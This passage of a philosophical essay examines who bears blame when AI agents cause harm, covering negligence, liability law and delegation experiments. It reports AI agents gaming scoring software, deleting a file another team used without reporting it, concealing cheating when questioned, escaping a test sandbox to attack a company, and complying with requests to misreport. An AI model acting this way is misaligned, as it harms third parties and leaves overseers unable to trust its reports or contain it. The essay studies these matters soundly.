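where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that trying out the benefits office's agent on old files would cost $4,000, and would reveal any bad method before it affected anyone. Suppose also that without a trial there is a 2 percent chance that the agent adopts a method that wrongly stops many families' payments, at a total cost of $500,000. Then P × L is $10,000, and skipping the trial is negligent. If the chance were 0.5 percent, P × L would be only $2,500, and the formula would not require the trial. Money is a poor measure of a month without food, and families who never chose the risk might reasonably demand more care than this. But the calculation gives an answer without anyone predicting what the agent will do to a particular family.

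*Culpable ignorance* covers people who did not know about a risk but are to blame for not knowing. In a 1983 example from the philosopher Holly Smith, a doctor damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. A recent journal article explained the danger, but he had not bothered to read it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a doctor deserves blame for the injury or only for not reading the article, but on either view he deserves some blame. A director who avoids asking how an AI agent behaves, in case the answer delays the project, has less excuse than the doctor. Some of the officials who left unwelcome legal advice on Robodebt in draft may have been in that position.

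In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) uses these ordinary faults to reply to Matthias and Sparrow. In his main example, an engineer sends out an autonomous vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict or control. She makes no effort to anticipate or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. Her inability to predict its behaviour obviously does not excuse her. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only where the harm does not result from carelessness or malice. He then challenges those who believe in gaps to describe a case in which someone handles an autonomous system with due care and is blameless because of the system's autonomy, though the same behaviour with an ordinary machine would have been blameworthy.

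Some philosophers hold that negligence is never blameworthy, because negligent people lack the thought that would make them guilty. Königs answers that, if so, the vehicle's autonomy has nothing to do with the engineer's innocence, since she would be equally innocent if she had carelessly left an ordinary van on a hill with the brake off.

His argument also weakens a common worry that responsibility gaps would remove the incentive to be careful. If careless people can still be blamed, punished and asked for compensation, they still have a reason to take care. This is persuasive as long as someone can find out who was careless, and the Robodebt inquiries showed that this can take a lot of work.

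### Reading the published rates

Due care depends on what a principal can find out, and principals can now find out a lot about AI agents. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the worst results, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

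Cheating here includes tampering with the software that scores the task, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. This resembles the benefits office case, where the agent harmed a family in pursuing its target.

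A director who had read the tracker could foresee that the agent might take a harmful shortcut, even if not that it would compare payroll records or stop this family's money rather than a neighbour's. It would be reckless to give unrestricted access to payments to a model that cheated in more than half of its test runs. A cheating rate of 0.8 percent makes the harm much less likely but no less foreseeable, and whether that rate is low enough depends on how much harm a single shortcut could do.

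Employers rarely have figures like these about a new clerk. If an applicant had taken forbidden shortcuts in half of his trial tasks, we would blame an employer who hired him and gave him access to the payment system. In this respect an AI agent can be more predictable than a human delegate, nearly the reverse of what Matthias expected. One reason is that most of the models behind today's agents stop learning before they are released, whereas his lift kept learning from each task. Testers can therefore examine the same model that customers will use, at least until the next version.

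The figures do not transfer neatly from a test to an office, though. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Other tests give very different results. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found rates as low as zero. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the older Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. A careful principal would treat the published rates as a reason to run a trial on the office's own work.

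The evidence is stronger on which kinds of misconduct occur than on how often they occur. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints from users about AI agents. Software classified 17.2 percent of them as destructive actions and 6.6 percent as unauthorised access. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't be converted into a rate without knowing how many tasks went well. They show, however, that users have been describing these kinds of behaviour in public for some time. Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its own tests of cyber skills and describes its figures as lower bounds, because its monitoring software may have missed some cases. All five leading models it tested cheated, and when testers asked them about it afterwards, they acknowledged wrongdoing less than half the time, according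 to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. So a principal also has warning that asking the agent is a poor way to find out what it did.

Not everyone has to read all this research. Someone who uses an agent to book restaurants can reasonably rely on the company that sells it, while an office that controls thousands of families' food money should do its own research. Developers have the least excuse for not knowing the risk. Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) states that the industry "lacks a general solution" to this kind of cheating. A company that knows this and sells agents anyway may be acting reasonably, but it cannot claim that the cheating was unforeseeable.

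### What is left of the gap

Matthias's argument still works for kinds of harm that nobody could have foreseen. Such harms are older than AI. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as safe gases for refrigerators, and two scientists first warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. It would be unfair to blame the manufacturers of the 1930s for that damage, but the same excuse doesn't cover manufacturers who later ignored the evidence.

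Ignorance about AI agents can end much sooner. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whether OpenAI should have foreseen this is debatable, since researchers had worried for years about AI systems breaking out of tests. After July, nobody could say this kind of harm was unknown. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that by September, AISI had tested an unreleased OpenAI model for similar behaviour in simulations and found more of it than in earlier models.

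A principal can foresee that an AI might misbehave in ways the principal has not thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable ways to cheat in programming tasks, partly to test whether instructions can prevent cheats they do not anticipate. Anyone who knows that researchers study this problem knows that a list of forbidden shortcuts may be incomplete. That knowledge is too vague to justify blaming the principal for every strange event, but it does justify general precautions, such as limiting access and keeping changes reversible. A principal who skipped those could be to blame even for a harm that nobody had imagined. Matthias's argument then applies only to harms that were unforeseeable in kind and that sensible general precautions would not have prevented.

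A responsibility gap can also arise when the kind of harm was foreseeable. Suppose the director reads the tests, chooses a reliable agent, runs a trial, limits the agent's access, and judges correctly that the remaining risk is worth taking, but the agent still stops the family's money. The director was not careless, so the family can blame no one, whereas it could have blamed an official who stopped the payment through carelessness. Königs would object that the comparison depends on which official we imagine, because one who innocently trusted the payroll figure would be blameless too. That objection is fair for any single case, but officials are sometimes careless, so replacing them with software that cannot deserve blame will sometimes leave no one to blame for a harm that would have been an official's fault. Whether the director should answer for the harm without being at fault is a separate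 question about the role of principal.

Matthias discusses a similar case, in which a program looks for lung cancer where no specialist is available. Its designers accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers, and everyone knows its limits. He thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer for a false alarm, and that seems right. But the programmer is innocent because the risk was reasonable, and would be innocent even if the rate of false alarms could be predicted exactly.

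### Liability in California and the European Union

California no longer lets defendants in civil cases make the simplest version of Matthias's argument. Assembly Bill 316 became law on October 13, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the section it added, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that is alleged to have caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

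The section that contains the ban still lets defendants raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability. The California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis sets out the state's general rule, which already makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". A company in a negligence case can therefore no longer argue that its agent acted by itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm. The moral argument reaches roughly the same conclusion. As people publish more test results and incident reports, the foreseeability defence will become harder to use.

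The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) relies less on foresight. It replaces product liability rules from 1985 and extends liability to software, including AI. Manufacturers must pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were not at fault, as the law blog Inside Privacy explains. An injured person still has to show that the product was defective, but courts can ease the burden of proof when technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must also consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold. The maker of Matthias's robot pet would therefore not be automatically excused because the pet kept learning after its sale.

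The new rules apply to products companies put on the market after December 8, 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Member states have until December 9 to write them into national law. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reported that many were moving slowly in June. Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Developers update AI agents often, so many existing agents may not stay exempt for long.

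Liability without fault gets an injured person paid, but it does not show that anyone deserves blame. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but here someone can be legally liable without being morally to blame. Foresight still matters, because manufacturers can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The directive would probably not help the family in the benefits case. It makes manufacturers and certain other businesses in the supply chain liable, not an office that merely uses the product, and it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss. The family would have to rely on other national law, which still allows claims based on fault, and what the director could have foreseen would matter to such a claim.

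## Whether an AI's own choices shift blame from the person who delegates

A director who should have foreseen that the AI agent might wrongly stop payments has a second defence, which is that the order was only to reduce overpayments and the agent chose how to do it. If an official had chosen that method, we would put much of the blame on the official. But if the agent's choice reduces the director's blame in the same way, no one bears that share of the blame, because on most views software cannot deserve it.

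### When someone else's choice breaks the chain

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that lawyers and ordinary people normally trace a harm back to a free, informed and deliberate human act and stop there. If a shopkeeper sells a man a kitchen knife and the man stabs his brother to death with it, we say that the man caused the death and the shopkeeper did not. English courts still reason this way. A man named Kennedy was convicted of manslaughter after he filled a syringe with heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the conviction in 2007 because the dead man had freely chosen to inject himself and knew what he was doing.

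People whose job is to prevent a certain choice cannot easily use this rule to avoid blame. In 1970 the House of Lords held that the British government could be liable for a yacht damaged by young offenders, who had slipped away while the officers in charge of them slept. Although the offenders acted freely, the officers were responsible for stopping them.

There is also an exception for *innocent agents*, who carry out someone else's crime without being responsible for it. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) gives the example of Grace, who mixes poison with sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. The boy does it, but the law treats Grace as the poisoner. The exception also covers delegates who act under deception or severe mental illness. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts an old English case in which a man named Saunders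 gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and, not knowing it was poisoned, gave the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murdering the child, although he had meant to kill only his wife.

Like Grace's son, an AI agent cannot deserve blame. But the boy only did what his mother had planned, whereas the benefits office's agent chose the method that did the harm. Whether this difference matters depends on why a free human choice shifts blame from people who acted earlier. One reason is that the person who chose can take the blame, so we need not look further back. On that reasoning, an AI agent's choice does not excuse the director. Another reason is that nobody controls what a free person decides, which might also be true of an AI agent.

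A principal who wants the harm is clearly to blame for it. A commander who sends a drone to a town to kill civilians has murdered whichever ones it kills. But Danaher, summarising work by the legal scholar Neha Jain, points out that the innocent-agent rule requires the principal to intend the crime or know that it will happen, so the rule does not cover a machine that goes beyond its orders.

*Command responsibility*, a doctrine of international criminal law, is broader. It holds superiors responsible for crimes by subordinates under their effective control if they knew of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Military commanders can also be responsible if they should have known. The doctrine suits officers who can find out what their troops are doing and intervene, but it fits much less well when the subordinate is a drone that is out of contact. It also requires that the subordinate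 committed a crime, which a drone cannot do.

Krook describes a case that neither doctrine covers. A user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money" and is shocked when it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people through a freelancing website to register the company and hold its meetings. Krook concludes that the user and the developer are not criminally liable, because neither intended a crime, and that the hired people are liable only if they knew what they were part of. This is right for crimes that require intent. But some crimes, including some kinds of manslaughter, require only recklessness or gross negligence, so a user who ignored an obvious danger to life could still be guilty of one. Moral blame for recklessness is wider, since it does not depend on what the criminal law covers.

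### Sparrow's argument by elimination

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) makes the best-known argument that an AI's choices leave nobody responsible. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It does so for reasons that could not justify the killing, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, and not because it mistook the soldiers for a threat. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft makes the choice.

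The programmers are responsible if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. And the more a system learns and chooses for itself, the less its choices come from its programmers. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

If the weapon were merely unpredictable, its commander would be responsible for its errors, just as an officer who fires long-range artillery takes responsibility for shells that go astray. But Sparrow thinks a weapon that really chooses its own targets is more than an inaccurate gun. He argues that at some point it becomes unfair to hold officers responsible for decisions they did not control.

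The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. To hold it responsible, we would have to be able to punish it, and Sparrow argues that punishment must cause suffering that could move us to sympathy. He does not expect machines to be capable of such suffering in the foreseeable future. If they were, we would have to care about their deaths as we care about soldiers' deaths, so there would be little point in sending them to war instead of soldiers.

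Sparrow adds the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he argues, we treat our enemies "like vermin", and their relatives cannot learn who is responsible or why. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. Anyone who agrees with Simpson and Müller that some deaths may acceptably be nobody's fault will reject this step from blame to permissibility.

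Sparrow's argument by elimination is weakest where it rules out the commander. He holds that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This is not true even of people, since a gang leader who orders a murder and the gunman who commits it are both fully responsible. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers is more persuasive. Children in battle make choices that their commanders do not control, but they understand too little to deserve punishment. He infers that when child soldiers kill civilians, nobody is responsible for the deaths.

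That is hard to accept, because the adult who gave a ten-year-old a rifle is an obvious person to blame. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. His guilt did not depend on what each child did in battle. The conviction shows that someone can deserve serious blame for delegating, even if we cannot trace each of the delegate's choices back to them. Sparrow could still accept the conviction, because it does not show that Lubanga was responsible for each killing.

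### Control over the risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, develops this point by comparing autonomous weapons with human subordinates. A US Army regulation makes commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do, although they obviously do not make every soldier's decisions. Himmelreich asks what a commander does control, and uses a demanding definition. A person controls an outcome if there is an order such that

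1. if the person gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
2. if the person did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander tells a drone to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets. The commander does not control whether the drone bombs a particular lorry, because in a slightly different situation it would have bombed something else or nothing. But the commander does control the broader outcome that the drone goes out and bombs some target or none. Himmelreich calls this a *probabilistic outcome* and argues that controlling it satisfies the requirement that people are responsible only for what they control.

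He supports this with the example of a killer who has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, but it would be absurd to excuse him on that ground. In another example, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous. The climber and one ranger die. The head of the team may have made the right decision and deserve no blame, but the ranger's family can still ask why the rescue attempt was worth the risk.

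"Some target or none" is so broad that controlling it amounts to controlling whether the drone takes off, but that much control is enough for the reply. Sparrow's argument requires that the commander lack control over anything relevant, and imposing a risk on people is clearly relevant. Himmelreich does not claim to have shown when the commander deserves blame. That depends on what the commander knew and whether the risk was reasonable. The same questions decide whether the benefits director was reckless or negligent.

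When a soldier shoots a prisoner, the soldier is responsible for the shooting, and the commander may also be responsible for having sent an undisciplined unit. If a drone kills the prisoner instead, the commander may be just as responsible for the risk, but nobody bears the responsibility the soldier would have had.

### Accepting blame in advance

Perhaps someone could volunteer to take that missing share. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept much of what Sparrow says about programmers and machines but think he overlooks this possibility. A president or general could publicly accept responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. The person must hold high rank, know that the weapons may act immorally, and agree without coercion. If nobody is willing to accept this responsibility,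 the army should not deploy the weapons.

Their model is a ship's captain, whose job includes accepting blame for what her officers do, even when no clear causal chain connects her to their actions. They admit that this resembles scapegoating, but argue that consent makes it fair.

Consent can transfer burdens. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend defaults, but she has not broken a promise, and the bank would be confused to resent her as though she had. Similarly, a general who signs may have to resign, pay or go to prison, but signing does not make him the kind of person who kills prisoners. Champagne and Tonkens reply that we can drop the assumption that blame requires a causal link to the deed. This seems to change what "blame" means. If the general had tested the weapon thoroughly and had good reason to trust it, a dead soldier's widow would have little reason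 to resent him for the killing itself.

The proposal still has practical value. Generals who know their own careers are at stake have a strong reason to test the weapons, and they cannot later say that someone else was in charge. If they sign without bothering to find out what the weapons do, they deserve blame for that in the ordinary way.

### The wish to punish

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, separates two problems that Matthias and others had treated as one. One is who compensates the victim, which he thinks the law can solve. The other is that people want to punish a wrongdoer, and there may be nobody who deserves it. Part of his evidence that people want this comes from experiments by Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, in which people tended to punish according to what the offender deserved, even when they claimed to care more about deterrence.

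Danaher argues that as robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for someone to punish. In his view, the robots will lack the mental capacities that blame requires. Their makers will often be neither malicious nor reckless, and any blame they do deserve will be spread thinly over large teams. Published tests of AI agents weaken this part of his argument, but it still applies when everyone has been careful.

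Someone who believes in punishing people because they deserve it might see no problem if nobody deserves punishment, since nobody is escaping it. Danaher accepts this, but worries that frustrated people may punish a scapegoat or direct their anger at the machine. In a study he cites, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it was more autonomous, and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. Companies could exploit this by designing machines that attract blame the companies deserve.

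Companies are an older example of agents that cannot be imprisoned. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that some organised groups can be responsible for what they do, and that this responsibility is more than the sum of their members' responsibility. List (2021) compares such groups with AI systems and tentatively suggests that AI systems could also be responsible agents under certain conditions.

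The analogy between AI agents and companies is weakest on punishment. Champagne and Tonkens point out that fining a company works because it hurts people who stood to gain from the company's profits. An AI agent normally has no money or shareholders. Even with companies, people often want more than a fine. Danaher notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, many wanted individual bankers punished as well as banks.

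List has also proposed allowing autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it is designed to be moral or someone agrees to take on liability for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that the first condition is too demanding, and that liability agreements can plausibly fill the gap only if we have an independent reason to hold the group responsible. The second objection is a good one, and it also applies to Champagne and Tonkens.

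List's view of groups may be more useful applied to the benefits office than to its software. The family can blame the office for deciding to use the agent, even if no single employee did anything seriously wrong. But they can do so only if that decision was a bad one.

### Answering without being at fault

The ranger's family in the mountain rescue example wanted an explanation, which was reasonable whether or not anyone was to blame. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener has developed this idea into a theory of *strict answerability*. It is "strict" in the legal sense that the duty to explain does not depend on intention, recklessness or negligence. He and other philosophers apply the theory to AI agents in the paper by Baum and colleagues.

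In their main example, a researcher who leads a group has an AI agent handle her correspondence. The agent sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, and arranges or declines meetings. It handles dozens of items an hour, so she cannot review each one without losing the benefit of the agent. Students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, when she is already booked, so the agent often turns them down. Each refusal looks sensible, but together they eventually cut one student off from supervision. The agent also exposes a collaborator's confidential draft.

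Baum and colleagues argue that the student can demand an answer before showing that the researcher was at fault, and that the demand itself obliges the researcher to reply. If only blame mattered, the student would have to show fault, perhaps that the researcher failed to tell the agent that supervision takes priority. That would be difficult because the student is unlikely to know what the instructions said.

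She may be able to justify the refusals, for instance because the other appointments were more urgent. Or she may offer an excuse, admitting that the instructions were inadequate but explaining why she could not reasonably have known. She can also argue that the agent did not cause the harm, or that her role did not require her to guard against it. If none of these replies is true, she can still acknowledge what happened and apologise. Having to answer does not in itself make her deserve blame, but she may well deserve it if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. The student keeps the right to an answer even if nobody can work out why the agent chose as it did.

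The collaborator's case tests the strict part of the theory. Suppose the researcher gave the agent good instructions about confidentiality and checked its work, but the draft still leaked in a way she had no reason to expect. The philosopher David Shoemaker would say she has nothing to answer for, because answerability requires an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what happened, and she had none at the time. Kiener replies that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against leaks in general. Taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against leaks, so she meets Shoemaker's requirement.

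A critic could say that this proves only that she had a duty to take precautions, and that she owes nothing more because she fulfilled it. Still, Kiener's view seems to match how we treat people in other cases. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of him if he pointed out that he was not at fault and drove on. The example also suggests that answerability without fault is much older than AI, which supports the continuity view.

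The main advantage for a victim is getting an explanation before anyone has to prove fault. Under Robodebt, people who had received benefits instead had to explain themselves to the department. The account can also give victims more than one person to ask. If the agent ignored good instructions because of a flaw in the software, the developer must answer as fully as the researcher.

This account has limits. A student who needs a reference from the researcher may not dare to demand anything, and Baum and colleagues accept that victims need recognised standing and resources to use their right. The account leaves open who should pay compensation. It covers a single person who uses an agent, but has not been fully extended to institutions. In a benefits office, the person who answers the family's letter may have had no say in choosing the agent or its instructions.

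### Paying for what a delegate does

Employers often have to pay for harm that was not their own fault. If a bakery's driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the bakery must compensate the cyclist even if it trained and supervised the driver well. Lawyers call this *vicarious liability*. They usually defend it by arguing that employers profit from the work, create its risks, and can insure against them. The same is true of an office that uses an AI agent. Danaher thinks combining vicarious and strict liability could solve the compensation problem, and mentions public insurance funds as an alternative.

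Courts have also ruled on whether employers are liable when employees go beyond their orders. In 2001 the House of Lords held a company liable for a warden who had sexually abused boys at its school boarding house. The abuse was the opposite of his job, but it was closely connected to the work the company had given him. But in 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who had published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal grudge. An AI agent that stops a family's money to reduce overpayments has no grudge and is doing the office's work badly. Employers ordinarily have to pay for harm that employees cause in this way.

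Vicarious liability does not carry over directly to AI, because it makes an employer liable for an employee's legal wrong, and an AI agent has no legal duties to breach. Lawmakers could instead ask whether a human employee who did the same thing would have committed a wrong. Or they could make the principal liable regardless, as some legal systems do with people who keep dangerous animals. California bans the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but this ban does not adopt either approach.

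Under rules like these, an AI agent's choice would do less to excuse the director than an official's choice does, because an official who chooses badly may take on much of the blame and an AI agent takes on none. The director would still be to blame for any carelessness in delegating, and can owe the family an answer even without having been careless. The office can pay compensation, but institutions and lawmakers have to arrange both who answers and who pays.

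If everyone was careful, nobody may deserve the blame that a human wrongdoer would. How much this matters depends on the case. A family that gets its money back with an honest explanation may not mind having no spiteful official to resent, and may even be glad that nobody wished it harm. The relatives of the soldiers in Sparrow's example lose more. The commander can tell them why he sent the aircraft, but nobody can answer to them for the decision to kill men who were already surrendering.

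## What people ask for when a machine will do it

The director of the benefits office never told the AI agent to take food money from eligible families, and can truthfully say that this was not the aim. Intention affects how much blame a person deserves, and can also determine what kind of act they performed.

### Lies, mistakes and not caring which

A woman tells a tourist that the last bus leaves at nine, when it really leaves at eight. She has made a mistake if she misread the timetable, but she has lied if she knew the right time and wanted him to miss the bus. Her words and their result are the same in both cases.

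The House of Lords relied on this distinction in *Derry v Peek* (1889). The directors of a tramway company in Plymouth told investors that it had the right to use steam power. But the company needed the government's consent, which the directors took for granted and mostly did not get. The company failed, and an investor sued the directors for deceit. He lost because they had honestly believed what they wrote, even if they had been careless. The court also held that people commit fraud if they make a false statement without caring whether it is true.

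Delegating makes it easier not to care whether a claim is true. A shopkeeper who writes "this heater has never caught fire" on a label knows whether he believes it. If he tells an AI agent to sell more heaters, the agent may put that sentence in an advertisement even though he has never thought about fires. It is then unclear whether he has lied, made a mistake or done neither.

### Leaving the lie out of the instruction

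*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people ask for more dishonesty when they do not have to state it explicitly. In the first experiment, 597 people in the United States took a standard honesty test. The task is to report ten die rolls, each of which earns its reported value in cents. The rolls were the same for everyone, and an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

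Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, and the experimenters varied how these participants instructed it. One group wrote explicit rules stating which number the program should report for each possible roll. Another group chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program. The reports were always accurate in one set, sometimes too high in another, and always six in the third. The last group set the program's goal on a seven-position dial, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

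| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| Through a program, with explicit rules | About 75% |
| Through a program, with training data | About 50% |
| Through a program, with a goal on a dial | About 15% |

A second experiment had 801 participants, and those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first experiment.

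The dial does seem to have made people less honest, but the drop from 95 to 15 percent probably exaggerates by how much. Köbis and colleagues counted people as honest only if they chose the "maximize accuracy" end, so six of the seven positions counted as cheating. If everyone had picked a position at random, about 14 percent would have seemed honest, which is close to the actual result. People did not pick at random, though. Between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial went all the way to "maximize profit", according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The main results also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

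Honesty fell even when people wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. These participants had written down the false numbers themselves, so they could not claim that the program had misunderstood them. Deniability therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps writing one dishonest rule feels less like lying than telling several lies in a row. The researchers think delegation makes cheating morally easier, but they base this on participants' behavior, because the answers to their questions about guilt and responsibility showed no clear pattern.

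In a follow-up led by Neele Engelmann, which Köbis describes in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, explaining how the system worked did not reduce unethical use. Changing the label did reduce it, since people were less likely to choose "maximize cheating" than "maximize profit". If people had misunderstood the dial, the explanation should have helped, so it seems more likely that many understood what they were asking for and preferred not to see it called cheating.

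### Asking in words

People usually instruct today's AI agents in words, not with a dial. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a chatbot to report die rolls for them, then stated which numbers they had expected each to report. By this measure, about 25 percent of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Independent readers judged about 40 percent of the instructions dishonest. Some participants may have wanted more cheating than they admitted, but the readers may also have been too suspicious. There was no evidence that people asked the chatbot to cheat more than they asked the human.

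But the human delegates complied with requests to cheat far less often than the machine did. Another 975 people carried out the instructions and could earn a bonus for reporting what the writer had expected. Some instructions were blatant, such as one that included the words "please cheat for the maximum". The human delegates fully complied with 42 percent of the requests for maximum cheating, while GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, fully complied with 93 percent. The result held when people and the chatbot received each other's instructions, so it did not depend on how the writers had addressed each of them.

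The fourth experiment used a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income. A 35 percent tax on what they declared went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity. This time people asked the machine to cheat slightly more than a human delegate, with average requests to declare 82.9 percent of their income, compared with 85 percent for the human. When told to declare nothing, human delegates fully complied 26 percent of the time, and the machine did so 61 percent of the time.

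Those two figures differ mainly because people more often compromised, by cheating less than the principal wanted. In this game, 39 percent of the human responses declared part of the income, compared with only 4 percent of the machine's. Human delegates were no more likely than the machine to be completely honest, and each declared all the income about 35 percent of the time.

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether a warning would stop four language models from cheating. Without a warning, Meta's Llama 3.3 complied with 79 percent of the requests for maximum cheating in the die task, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent. The mildest warning said that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. A more specific one said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the strongest forbade it "under any circumstances". The researchers put each warning either in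 the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's message.

Any of the six combinations was enough to make GPT-4 mostly honest. The three newer models usually kept cheating unless the outright ban appeared at the end of the user's message. That ban also worked best in the tax game. The researchers point out that somebody who wants to cheat is unlikely to add it. An employer could have software add it to every instruction from staff, but someone would first have to write a separate ban for each kind of task.

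All four models are old, and a model's compliance depends on how its developer trained it, so these rates should not be applied to the agents on sale today. The results about what people ask for concern human behavior, so they are likely to stay relevant longer.

### Handing over a choice with nothing to gain

People also delegate for reasons other than money. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, ran two experiments with 5,639 participants, who had nothing to gain from the decision. Participants could choose between a $5 donation to buy a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation to buy vitamin A for seven children. They could also leave the choice to a delegate and never learn the outcome. Where the choice was real, the researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten.

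In the first experiment, conducted mainly with students in Karlsruhe, 17 percent of participants delegated when they could delegate to an AI, and 6.75 percent when they could delegate to another participant. In the second, which used broader German and American samples, the figures were 27.8 percent and 18.3 percent. This is surprising because earlier surveys found that people dislike letting machines make moral decisions. Apparently many people mind this less when they would otherwise have to make the decision themselves.

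Hüholt and Szech think people use AI to get rid of responsibility and persuade themselves that it is competent enough to justify this. To test the idea, they made the choice hypothetical for some participants. When participants could delegate to an AI, they rated its moral abilities at 2.81 out of 5 if the choice was real and 2.63 if it was hypothetical. When they could delegate to a person instead, their ratings of AI did not differ between real and hypothetical choices. The 0.18-point difference is small, but it probably reflects the situation rather than the kind of person in each group, because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random.

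The reasons people gave fit the theory less well. In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, and 19 percent said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4 percent and 44 percent. The belief that the AI would choose better may have been sincere or an excuse. Either way, participants had little basis for it, because the researchers had told them nothing about how the AI worked. The AI was a neural network that learned to imitate other participants' choices.

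Even if people do want to avoid responsibility, that is not always a bad motive. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that it can be good to let machines take over some choices in which every option involves a serious moral loss. A doctor with one ventilator and two equally sick patients might reasonably prefer a machine to choose. The benefits director does not face such a choice, because paying eligible families is compatible with recovering real overpayments.

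### Blame-shifting before AI

Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, studied people who did have something to gain. They used a dictator game, in which each participant divided $10 with another player, who had to accept the result. About 35 percent chose to involve ChatGPT, although this made the experiment much longer, and they gave the other player significantly less than those who didn't. Because participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, its users might have been more selfish to begin with. This explanation is less plausible because people who generally cared more about others were more likely to use it.

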